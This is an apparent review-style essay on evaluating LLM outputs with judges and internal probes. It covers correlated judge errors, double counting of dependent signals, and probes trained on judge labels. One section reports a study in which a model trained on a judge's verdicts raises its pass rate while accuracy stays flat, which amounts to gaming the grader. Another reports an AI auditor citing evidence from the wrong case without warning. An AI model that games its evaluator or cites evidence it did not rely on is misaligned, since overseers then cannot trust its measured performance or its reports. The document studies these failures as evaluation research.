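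Mukherjee and Sitaram come closest to this test in published work. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the judges were wrong more often than right, but the probe was usually right, even after the surface controls. It therefore could not have been repeating the judges' verdicts. However, its training labels came from the same benchmark, so it could have learned where those verdicts are wrong. Mukherjee and Sitaram also caution that a probe can read information from a judge's hidden states that the judge did not use in its decision.

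The main difficulty is getting enough labelled answers, because a good judge makes few errors. With 90 errors of one kind and 70 of the other, an AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.09. Collecting those 160 errors from a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would take about 3,200 labelled answers. When one kind of error is rare, the test can be nearly useless. In one of Lu's checks, the conflict set had 857 wrong but endorsed answers and only 4 right but rejected ones, and one 95% interval ran from 0.50 to 0.98.

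As with estimates of accuracy, the labelled answers should be a random sample. Labelling only the answers with the lowest probe scores would catch few of the errors that the probe shares with the judge. If the probe's AUROC were near 0.5 on a random sample of the answers the judge passed, a high probe score would add almost no evidence beyond the judge's Yes, and counting it as a second confirmation would overstate the chance that the answer is right.

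## How two dependent signals get counted twice

When a probe agrees with a judge's Yes, the agreement adds evidence that the answer is right only if the probe would be less likely to agree if the answer were wrong.

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence the agreement provides. It is easiest to apply to odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. In the earlier example, 700 of 1,000 answers are right, so the odds before any grading are 700/300, or 2.33. The judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The ratio of these rates, 0.90/0.30 = 3, is the likelihood ratio of a Yes. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 2.33 × 3 = 7 right answers for each wrong one among the answers the judge passes, which matches the earlier 87.5%.

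The probe's result then multiplies the odds again, but its rates must come from the answers that the judge passed:

odds after both pass = 7 × (share of right answers passed by the judge that the probe also passes) / (share of wrong answers passed by the judge that the probe also passes).

Double counting happens when an evaluator uses the probe's overall rates in this fraction. Those rates are correct only if the two signals are independent given the truth, meaning that within the right answers, and within the wrong ones, the judge's verdict gives no information about the probe's result. Two accurate signals can be independent in this sense and still agree often, because both are usually right.

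### Three probes with the same error rates

Suppose the team chooses a cutoff at which the probe, like the judge, passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The table shows three probes that fit this description. Tested alone, they would look identical. (Half answers are expected counts.)

| Relation to the judge | Right answers that pass both | Wrong answers that pass both | Likelihood ratio of the probe's pass | Share right |
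|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent given the truth | 567 | 27 | 3 | 95.5% |
| Partly dependent | 598.5 | 63 | 1.36 | 90.5% |
| Exact copy | 630 | 90 | 1 | 87.5% |

The partly dependent probe passes 95% of the right answers that the judge passed and 70% of the wrong ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.70 = 1.36. Of the answers the judge passed, 12.5% are wrong. An evaluator who assumed independence would expect the error rate to fall to 4.5% among answers that also pass the probe, but it falls only to 9.5%, a reduction of 3 points instead of 8.

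Double rejections are also less reliable than they look. The judge and the partly dependent probe both reject 38.5 correct answers and 183 wrong ones, so 17% of the answers they both reject are correct. If the two signals were independent, 4.5% would be.

A team can check for dependence before labeling new answers if it already knows the model's accuracy and the two signals' error rates. If the judge and the probe were independent, they would agree on 748 of the 1,000 answers. The partly dependent pair agrees on 883. The team can tell from the excess that the signals are dependent, but not whether they share errors mainly on right answers or on wrong ones.

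### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this kind of dependence among nine judges from seven model families. The judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it is to choose the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli used the majority label as the reference.

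For each judge, Kohli made a list with a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct label, then computed the correlation between each pair of lists. The mean correlation on MNLI was 0.391. To express this as an effective number of votes, suppose that *k* judges all have error rate *p* and that each pair has error correlation *r*. The share of judges that are wrong about an item then has variance

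p(1 − p) × [1 + (k − 1) × r] / k.

With *m* independent judges, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The nine judges on MNLI had a mean correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. The figures for the other two datasets were 2.35 and 2.48. Adding more judges with the same mean correlation could never raise the MNLI figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

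All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. Kohli calculates that unanimous labels from independent judges with similar accuracy would have been right about 99.98% of the time. Across all items, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although a team would need correct labels to know which judge was best.

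Judges from different developers were still correlated. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from two developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the mean correlation to 0.456.

Ambiguous items can't be the main explanation for these shared errors, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. Ambiguity may still explain some of the errors, where the judges all chose a reasonable reading that most people did not.

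### The same correlation can mean different things

Kohli studied judges, not probes, so applying the result to a judge and a probe is an inference. The formula itself needs only two lists of errors. In the partly dependent example, the judge and the probe make 160 errors each and share 101.5 of them: 63 wrong answers that both pass and 38.5 right answers that both reject. The correlation is

(0.1015 − 0.16²) / (0.16 × 0.84) = 0.56,

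and the effective number of votes is 2 / (1 + 0.56) = 1.28.

That number summarises the dependence, but it can't replace the table of conditional rates. Consider two more probes with the same overall error rates, each sharing 101 errors with the judge:

- One passes all 90 of the wrong answers that the judge passed. Together, they pass 571 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so 86.4% of the doubly passed answers are right. This is lower than for the judge alone.
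- The other passes only 31 of those 90 wrong answers but rejects all 70 right answers that the judge rejected. Together, they pass 630 right answers and 31 wrong ones, or 95.3% right.

Both pairs have a correlation of 0.56 and 1.28 effective votes. Yet the probe's agreement slightly lowers confidence in the shared verdict in one pair, and is about as good as independent evidence in the other.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found that the effective number of votes is a poor guide to accuracy. Their judges chose the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had a mean error correlation of 0.21, or about 3.5 effective votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, or 1.4 effective votes, and made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.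 But these three judges' majority vote was right on 93.3% of 400 pairs, compared with 60.3% for the ten weaker judges, with ties counted as errors. Strong judges make few errors, so a panel of them can be accurate even if they share most of their errors.

The effective number of independent votes can rise even as a panel gets worse. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of 2,000 pairs, choosing pairs where judges with a strong position bias already favoured the response that the reversal would make wrong. With 20% of labels reversed, the correlation among votes had fallen from 0.22 to 0.07, and the implied effective number had risen from 3.4 to 6.0. Decisions backed by at least three quarters of the judges were right 90% of the time with 5% of labels reversed, but only 79% of the time with 20% reversed.

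Dependence can also make significance tests overconfident. Hossain and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses on samples of 100 pairs, each with votes from ten judges. One test treated the 1,000 votes as independent, and another treated each pair as one observation. In 28% of the samples from one category of questions, only the test on pooled votes found a significant difference. On mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of samples. The preferred responses really were better by the reference labels, so the extra findings were correct, but the test overstated the evidence for them. Likewise, if a judge and a probe both score the same 1,000 answers, there are 1,000 observations, not 2,000.

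### How much new evidence a probe might bring

The partly dependent probe is invented, but its overlap with the judge is plausible. It is right on 58.5 (37%) of the judge's 160 errors, which is within the range Liu and colleagues found when they compared internal signals with one another.

A probe on a model that judges its own answers could overlap even more with the model's verdicts, since Lu found that correctness directions often follow self-judgement. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between a probe's score and the difference between the log-probabilities of Yes and No when the model checked its own answer. This is a correlation between scores rather than errors, so it can't go into the formula for effective votes, but it suggests that the model's verdict already contained much of the probe's information. Gulati and Wunder read their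 probe and p(Yes) from the same judging pass, so a misreading of the problem in that pass could affect both.

Even a signal from a different kind of system may share the judge's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with Jev Choice, a decision model that is not a language model. On 84 items that Jev Choice got confidently wrong, 96% of the 252 verdicts from three language models repeated its wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the figure would be about 50%. Some of these items could be mislabeled, which would produce the same agreement, so a sample would be worth checking by hand.

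### Why disagreements are not enough

A natural remedy is to have a person review the answers on which the judge and the probe disagree. In the partly dependent example, this means reviewing 117 answers. If the reviewers are always right, they correct 58.5 of the judge's 160 errors, or one for every two answers reviewed. They never see the remaining errors, which are 63 wrong answers that pass both and 38.5 right answers that fail both. If the signals were independent, reviewers would check 252 answers and correct 126 errors, leaving 34.

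Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, designed a method for errors that every judge shares. Despite the name, JuryProbe does not read hidden states. Its "probe" is a labelled set of false claims, which it uses to test a panel of judges. It measures two things:

- the correlation between the judges' errors on false claims
- the rate at which all the judges accept a false claim, divided by the rate expected if their errors were independent.

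This measure is closer to the conditional table than Kohli's overall correlation is, because it uses only false claims. In the partly dependent example, the ratio would be 63/27, or 2.3. JuryProbe treats a panel as risky if the correlation is above 0.15, the ratio is above 1.5 and a permutation test shows that the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. For a risky panel, it sends every claim that the majority accepts back to the same judges with a trusted reference text, and it treats rejections as final.

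Zhou and Lin tested three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on factual claims, half of which they had made false by changing a number or a name. The panel counted as risky in all ten random splits of both datasets. The table shows the results for changed numbers, averaged over the splits, each with 300 test claims:

| Policy | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Judge calls with a reference |
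|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without references | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Check claims on which the judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| JuryProbe: check every claim the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking disagreements missed the 20.1% of false claims that all three judges had accepted. JuryProbe caught these with only slightly more calls, but it still rejected 42% of true claims because it never rechecks a rejection. That may be acceptable when the aim is to keep false claims out, but an evaluator who used this policy to estimate a model's accuracy would get far too low a figure unless they also checked a sample of the rejected answers.

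The improvement comes from the references. As Zhou and Lin point out, JuryProbe treats a risky panel exactly as a policy of always checking accepted claims would. Its diagnostic only determines whether the checks are worth running. The perfect result also depends on trusted references that directly contradict the altered claims. On scientific claims, with references found by a simple keyword search, false acceptances fell from 21.1% to 2.1%, but acceptances of true claims also fell, from 59.5% to 32.6%.

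A panel that passes the diagnostic on one dataset can still be unsafe on another. Zhou and Lin took a panel that had passed on self-contradictory claims and tested it on claims with changed numbers. The panel accepted up to 42.9% of the new false claims. They recommend repeating the diagnostic with fresh labels, and they do not claim to have shown when a panel's agreement can be trusted on natural data.

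### Fitting the signals together

Another remedy is to learn the dependence from labelled answers. With one Yes/No judge and one pass/fail probe, the joint model is just a table:

| Result | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 598.5 | 63 | 90.5% |
| Only the judge passes | 31.5 | 27 | 53.8% |
| Only the probe passes | 31.5 | 27 | 53.8% |
| Both reject | 38.5 | 183 | 17.4% |

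A team that fills in this table with reference labels can read off the probability for each result, and no assumption about independence is needed. The same table can be written as a formula, with *J* and *P* equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection:

log odds that the answer is right = −1.56 + 1.71 J + 1.71 P + 0.38 J P.

If the signals were treated as independent, each pass would get a weight of 3.04, nearly twice as much. The last term adjusts for cases where both signals pass the answer.

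With more signals, the table grows too quickly to fill in, so a model has to simplify it. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a model with a term for each pair of judges. The paper shows that these terms cancel if the judges depend on each other in the same way on both classes of items. A weighted vote is then still the best rule, but its weights must account for the dependence.

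They also give an example in which assuming independence reverses the conclusion. Two of three judges usually vote alike, while the third tends to differ from them. On one item, the two similar judges split and the third votes Yes, so there are two Yes votes and one No. A calculation that uses each judge's true error rates but assumes independence gives a 96.8% chance that the correct label is Yes. The true chance is 3.8%, because this combination of votes is much rarer when the correct label is Yes than when it is No. The example shows that knowing each judge's accuracy is not enough, but it is extreme, since this combination would occur on only about one item in 400.

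In tests with six real judges, the model with pairwise terms was more accurate than weighted voting on relevance (90% vs. 82%), toxicity (79% vs. 72%) and summaries (68% vs. 61%). Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted these models without correctness labels, using 1,000 to 3,000 items per task.

Given these results, Kohli's conclusion that better aggregation cannot overcome correlation seems too strong. Kohli's main alternatives to majority voting either assumed independence or weighted judges only by accuracy, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. A method that did use the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than majority voting on another. So modelling dependence can help, but a team should confirm the gain on labelled answers it did not use for fitting.

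*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) is a good example of how to combine internal and output signals. Li, Ma and Wang predict errors by Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. They first train five predictors on different kinds of information, such as the answer's text, its token probabilities and the question. They then train another model to combine the five scores, using answers that the predictors had not seen so that it does not give too much weight to a predictor that memorised its training data. Finally, they add a score from hidden states and measure how much the combination improves.

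On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. When the models had to recall the identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. Hidden states alone predicted errors better on the recall task than on the multiple-choice one, but so did the output signals. For Qwen, the identifier it wrote was enough to predict errors with an AUROC of 0.983, which left little room for improvement. A probe's standalone AUROC is therefore a poor estimate of how much it would improve a judge.

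Without labels, a team can't be sure that a score points in the right direction. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the margin behind the judges' verdicts had an AUROC of 0.431, so higher confidence went with more errors. A plain average of internal signals from several judges also failed, but averaging them after aligning their directions beat the best single judge.

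Combining the judge's verdict with an interpretability signal is legitimate when the team fits the weights to reference labels, tests the combination on other answers and shows that it beats the judge alone. The labels must not come from the judge, because the combination would then learn to reproduce the judge's errors. The result is a single estimate of whether the answer is right, which already includes the judge's verdict, so citing that verdict as further support would count it twice.

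The estimate also depends on the accuracy of the model being graded. If the judge and the partly dependent probe keep the same conditional pass rates on a model that is right only half the time, the odds that an answer is right after passing both are 1 × 3 × 1.36 = 4.07. About 80% of the answers that pass both are therefore right, down from 90.5%. A team that reused the old table would report about half the real error rate for these answers.

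A team with too few labels to fit a combination can report the two signals separately and check a random sample of the answers that pass both. With 100 labels and an observed error rate of 9.5%, the margin of error would be about 6 points, too wide to rule out the 4.5% expected if the signals were independent. With 200 labels, it would be about 4 points, just narrow enough to rule that out.

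## Probes trained on a judge's labels

If a probe was trained on a judge's labels, its agreement with that judge is not independent evidence that the judge is right. Training on a judge's labels is common because a probe needs hundreds or thousands of labeled answers, and long free-form answers often have no answer key.

In the earlier example, the judge is wrong about 160 of 1,000 answers. A probe trained on the judge's verdicts that reproduced every one of them would have an AUROC of 1.0 against the judge's labels, but it would be right about only 840 answers, or 84%. A probe that detected correctness perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.81 against the same labels, because it would differ from them on the 160 errors. A team that used the judge's labels to choose between the two probes would therefore choose the less accurate one.

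### When a probe learns the judge's errors

Imperfect labels don't always produce an equally imperfect probe. Write P(right) for the chance that an answer with a given hidden state is right. If the judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones regardless of the hidden state, then

chance of a Yes = 0.90 × P(right) + 0.30 × (1 − P(right)) = 0.30 + 0.60 × P(right).

With enough verdicts, a probe would learn to predict the chance that the judge marks an answer right. Since this chance rises with P(right), the probe would rank answers in the same order as one trained on reference labels. Only its calibration would be off. A score of 0.60 would mean a 50% chance of being right, and an answer that was certainly wrong would still score 0.30.

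A probe's ranking of answers becomes less accurate when the judge makes systematic errors, such as passing wrong answers that are fluently argued. If the hidden states contain information about fluency, the probe can learn to pass those answers too. Testing the probe on more of the judge's labels would hide the problem, because the probe scores higher when it copies the judge's systematic errors.

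### Hallucinated names and dates, labelled by Claude

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters wrote long answers to factual prompts. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Entities with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinated.

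The basic probe is linear and scores every token, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. Sonnet 4 also labelled the long-form test answers. On the LongFact prompts, the linear probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.87 and the LoRA version 0.90, compared with 0.71 for the best uncertainty measure. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of hallucinated ones.

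Obeso and colleagues checked Sonnet 4's labels in three ways:

- A person labelled 50 entities independently and agreed with Sonnet 4 on 84% of them. With so few entities, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 92%.
- They planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. Sonnet 4 caught 80.6% of these but also flagged 15.8% of the entities it extracted from unchanged text.
- Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 test answers. Against the new labels, AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for the Llama 3.1 8B probe and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the 70B one.

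The third check is good evidence that the probes had not merely learned Sonnet 4's quirks, but it can't rule out errors that both Claude models make. The scores are a little high for labels of this quality. If 16% of the labels in each class were wrong, and the errors were unrelated to the hidden states, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.84. The LoRA probes for the two Llama models scored 0.89 to 0.93 on the long-form prompts written for training and testing them. Perhaps the labels are better than the human check suggests, the errors fall mostly in one class, or the probes have learned some of the errors. The human check covered only fifty entities, which is too few to distinguish these explanations.

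TriviaQA provides a more independent test because a judge can check responses against known answers. Linear probes trained only on Sonnet 4's long-form labels came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on TriviaQA, so they seem to detect something about factual accuracy beyond Sonnet 4's opinion. The test was fairly easy, though, because it included only questions that the model got either right on all five attempts or wrong on all five.

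### Internal features as a training reward

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, go a step further and use probes to train a model. Their system flags claims that Gemma 3 12B has probably hallucinated and asks the model to correct or retract each one. Other probes score these interventions, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. Several systems are involved:

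| Task | System |
|---|---|
| Labelling the probes' training data | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search to check facts |
| Flagging doubtful claims | Probes on Gemma's hidden states |
| Rewarding interventions | Probes on the original Gemma, plus Gemma as a judge of readability and substance |
| Choosing among 32 interventions at test time | A majority vote on whether to correct or retract, then the reward probes |
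| Grading the final results | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same prompts and tools |

Prasad and colleagues rightly did not use the reward probes to grade the result. They also ran the probes on a frozen copy of Gemma during training, so the model could not earn reward by changing its own hidden states. But Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final result, which is why they call most labels "internally consistent by construction". If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of correction, the probes will reward it, training will make it more common, and Gemini will count it as a success.

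The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, from about 17.5 per answer to a net 7.4. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 come from the trained model hallucinating less on its own, 35 from inserting interventions as the model writes, which reduces hallucinations in the rest of the answer, and 13 from the corrections and retractions. The untrained model with the same monitoring and interventions achieves a reduction of about 31%, so training and choosing among 32 candidates add about 27 points.

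Training also made the model too willing to change claims that the monitoring probe flagged. When the probe wrongly flagged a supported claim, the untrained model kept the claim 29% to 44% of the time, while the trained model almost never did. The 58% figure includes each change to a wrongly flagged claim, about 0.9 per answer, as a new error.

The reuse of Gemini matters most in the comparison between probes and judges, because the probes had the advantage of being trained on labels from the system that graded the comparison. When the probes chose among 256 interventions from the untrained model, 34% of correctly flagged hallucinations were successfully corrected or retracted, compared with 22% when Gemma rated the interventions. In an earlier version of the project, a model trained on Gemma's ratings hallucinated more than before, but Prasad and colleagues did not repeat that experiment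 with the final method.

They also checked more than 500 random examples by hand but don't report how often they agreed with Gemini. That rate would have been informative, since at 84% agreement, 500 examples give a margin of error of about 3 points. Without it, the 58% is best read as a reduction in claims that Gemini rejects. Having people or an unrelated fact-checker grade a sample of the final answers would show how much of the reduction remains when Gemini isn't the judge.

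### What happens when a model trains against its judge

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that a judge can fail badly as a measure of progress once a model has trained on its verdicts. In each round, Qwen3 4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems and judged them without a reference answer. Preference training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. To keep accuracy low, Zhou had the model answer in a fixed format without reasoning first.

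Zhou measured correctness by comparing final answers with the answer key, which neither the model nor the judge saw. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on the 1,319 test problems, averaged over three runs, had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control that rewarded matches with the answer key instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the problem was the judge's verdicts rather than the training method.

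Other judges were fooled too. In one run, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 76% to 92% for Gemma 3 12B and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3 14B. Agreement from a second judge would therefore have been weak evidence that the first was right. A probe trained on these judges' verdicts could easily have the same weakness, although Zhou did not test probes.

Selection can have the same effect without any training. Zhou had Qwen3 1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and pick the one it judged best. The share of chosen programs that passed their unit tests barely moved, from 27% to 29%, but the gap between that share and the judge's pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. A team that uses a judge or probe to select answers therefore can't use the same score to report how good those answers are.

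The problem is much smaller when a model is usually right. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was 76% to 88%, and the gap after training was about 9 to 13 points. It also does not always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, the judge's pass rate rose significantly in only three of five runs.

Zhou's remedy is to have the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the model's. On 128 problems, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers with this method, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found that it backfired on a task that neither of the paper's two judges solved in three attempts. A team can check for this ability by having the judge attempt the tasks and scoring its answers with tests it has not seen.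 In that paper, the check cost about 3 pence for the smaller judge and 15 pence for the larger one.

### A reward that did improve accuracy

A training reward can work without reference answers. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge of about 26 billion parameters whose score comes from a trained layer on its last hidden state. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, froze it, and used its scores as the reward to train Qwen3 1.7B on competition mathematics. Accuracy on MATH500, measured only with reference answers, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Rewards based on reference answers gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%.

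This judge was much larger than the model it trained, and the model already got most problems right, which left less room for the kind of failure Zhou found. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems the model mostly failed, the judge became overconfident, giving an average score of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were right. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on the answer key, though the difference was not statistically clear. The results come from one training run per reward, and the company that built the judge ran the study. But the design is sound because the final grades did not use the reward, and readers could not have distinguished this success from Zhou's failure by the reward alone.

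### What to keep separate

The most defensible use of judge labels is to fit a probe. A probe fitted to them can rank answers well if the judge's errors are close to random, and a later test can show whether it does. Human labels may be better, even in small numbers. Mukherjee and Sitaram fitted probes to human preferences and used them to label training data for other models. On a test with trusted labels, those models beat models trained on the judges' verdicts in four of five comparisons and tied in the fifth.

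Calibration needs reference labels, because a probe calibrated to a judge's verdicts predicts the chance of a Yes verdict, not the chance that the answer is right. Radharapu and colleagues state that their method does not work in areas without trusted labels, and that a probe may need retraining whenever the judge changes.

The reported test needs reference labels that were not used to fit or calibrate the probe, or to choose settings such as its layer and threshold. These labels should also be hard to predict from superficial features. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that labels based on how an item was produced can all be correct and still be useless for testing a judge. For example, if every wrong answer in a test came from a weaker model with a clumsier style, a judge could get a perfect score by recognising the style.

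Evaluators should not use a signal in the reported test if it was also used as a reward or to select answers. They can still report it as a measure of how training went, next to accuracy on reference labels.

Judge labels are cheap and arguably good enough if someone audits them. Using probes can also save a lot of money. Prasad and colleagues estimate that rewarding 300 training steps with Gemini would have cost at least $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for their probes. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, most pipelines treat a judge's output as the truth or try to correct it with methods such as repeated prompts, so even a modest audit would be an improvement.

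But an audit is valid only for the answers it covers, and training changes the answers. Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 96.4% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. Correcting its pass rate of 71.6% with these rates gives

(0.716 − 0.651) / (0.964 − 0.651) = 0.21,

which matches the true accuracy. Applying the same correction after training gives

(0.938 − 0.651) / (0.964 − 0.651) = 0.92,

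when the true accuracy was still about 20%. In the run for which Zhou reports new error rates, the judge now accepted 96.5% of right answers and 90.6% of wrong ones. With rates that close, an error of one point in the pass rate would move the corrected accuracy by about 17 points. At that stage, it would be better to measure accuracy directly on a random sample of the trained model's answers.

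## Internal evidence in audit reports

A team can check a probe's scores against reference labels. Internal signals are harder to check when an audit report cites them as written evidence, for example by noting that a feature labelled "transparency" was active. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested such citations by giving an auditor internal evidence from the wrong case.

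Yoo used 60 passages from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policy documents. The auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote reports listing the policy issues in each passage, who had which obligations, and the evidence for each finding. The internal evidence came from another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. Yoo used each passage under ten evidence conditions, keeping the instructions and auditor the same, which gave 600 reports.

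### The evidence packages

In the simplest condition, the auditor had only the passage. In another, it also had surface evidence, which was up to five sentences from the passage with the most words such as "risk", "compliance" and "provider". Four conditions each added one kind of internal evidence instead:

- Sparse autoencoder evidence lists the features that were most active on the passage, with their labels.
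- Logit lens evidence shows which words Gemma would favour if a middle layer were its last one.
- Steering evidence records how Gemma's next-word predictions change when Yoo adds a direction associated with legal obligations to its hidden states.
- Activation descriptions are short sentences about what the hidden states might mean.

Yoo wrote the activation descriptions from the sparse autoencoder results, to stand in for the output of a tool that reads hidden states directly. An auditor who cited both the descriptions and the autoencoder results would therefore count the same evidence twice.

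A seventh condition used raw, machine-written feature labels without human review. The last three used larger packages. One contained all four kinds of internal evidence, and another added the surface evidence to those four. The third was the shuffled control, which looked like the full internal package but held the evidence for a different passage, and the auditor did not know about the swap. The auditor was instructed to treat the passage as the main source of truth and to cite only entries that directly supported a finding.

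### How the reports scored

Before seeing any reports, human reviewers wrote a brief for each passage that set out the correct issues and obligations. They then scored reports from four conditions on four criteria, each from 1 to 5. Correctness measures how well the report matches the brief, and grounding measures how well its main claims are tied to specific text in the passage. Usefulness measures whether the report would help an auditor notice the issue. Misuse measures how much the report relies on irrelevant or overinterpreted internal evidence, so a lower score is better.

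| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Replacing surface evidence with internal evidence hardly changed correctness, but it lowered grounding in 53 of the 60 cases. The auditor made 10.1 citations per report, up from 3.9 with surface evidence.

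The auditor did better with both internal and surface evidence than with internal evidence alone. In one case, the passage contained two articles of a Chinese regulation on recommendation algorithms, one requiring inspectors to keep personal data confidential and the other giving people a right to complain. The report based on internal evidence alone covered mainly confidentiality, while the one based on both kinds covered both articles fully. Across all 60 cases, however, the gain over surface evidence alone was small. Usefulness rose in 17 cases, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 40, and misuse rose in every case.

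### Correct reports that cite the wrong evidence

Of the 60 reports in the shuffled control, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. They were largely right about the passage but cited internal evidence about a different one. For the Chinese regulation, the shuffled report correctly identified the confidentiality duty but supported it with evidence about transparency from another case. Only 3 of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak, and only one of those named an internal tool.

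The auditor could still read the passage, so it could reach the right conclusion whatever the evidence package contained. A correct conclusion therefore doesn't validate the signal cited for it. Yoo's automatic check wouldn't have caught the problem either, because it confirms that every cited entry exists in the package, and a shuffled report can pass that check.

The auditor cited 93.2% of the available feature labels when they came from the right passage and 95.9% when they came from the wrong one. The likelihood ratio of a citation is therefore 0.932 / 0.959 = 0.97, so a citation is no evidence that the label belongs to the case. The 93.2% figure is based on only about 73 labels, but that is enough to show a large difference if there were one.

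The figure of 39 depends only on the correctness scores, because every shuffled report scored 5 for misuse. The 39 are the reports that scored 4 for correctness, and 20 of the other 21 scored 3. Two reviewers who scored the same reports on 20 cases gave the same correctness score only 48% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Another pair of reviewers could easily have counted more or fewer than 39.

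The experiment's design also partly determined the misuse scores. Reports with only surface evidence had no internal evidence to misuse, and they all scored 1. In the shuffled control, any citation of internal evidence was irrelevant by design. The citation rates and missing warnings are therefore better evidence of the auditor's behaviour than the gap between misuse scores of 1.00 and 5.00.

Reports based on shuffled evidence, which was irrelevant to the case, were less correct than those based on surface evidence in 54 of the 60 cases. For a passage from the EU AI Act, for example, the report based on shuffled evidence missed part of a rule that certain systems always count as high-risk if they profile people.

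Evidence from the right case can be misleading too. In a separate test, Yoo looked for hidden states that affect Gemma's answers to short two-choice questions about legal wording. The method was to copy a hidden state from a run on the original prompt into a run on an altered one, and measure how much of the correct answer's lead returned:

recovery = (lead after copying − lead in altered run) / (lead in original run − lead in altered run).

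For questions about whether a rule is binding, copying the state at the last token recovered about 20% of the lead at layer 7 and 14% at layer 8, but this effect disappeared when the prompt was worded differently. For questions about who holds authority, copying the state had no clear effect at any location. These results come from only six pairs of prompts per type of question, but they give little reason to treat a broad label such as "accountability" as an explanation of how Gemma interprets a law.

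### Citing a source and relying on it

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes a similar distinction for models that cite documents. Under its definitions, a citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the answer depended on the document. If a model already knows the capital of Germany, answers from memory, and then cites a document that supports the answer, the citation is correct but not faithful.

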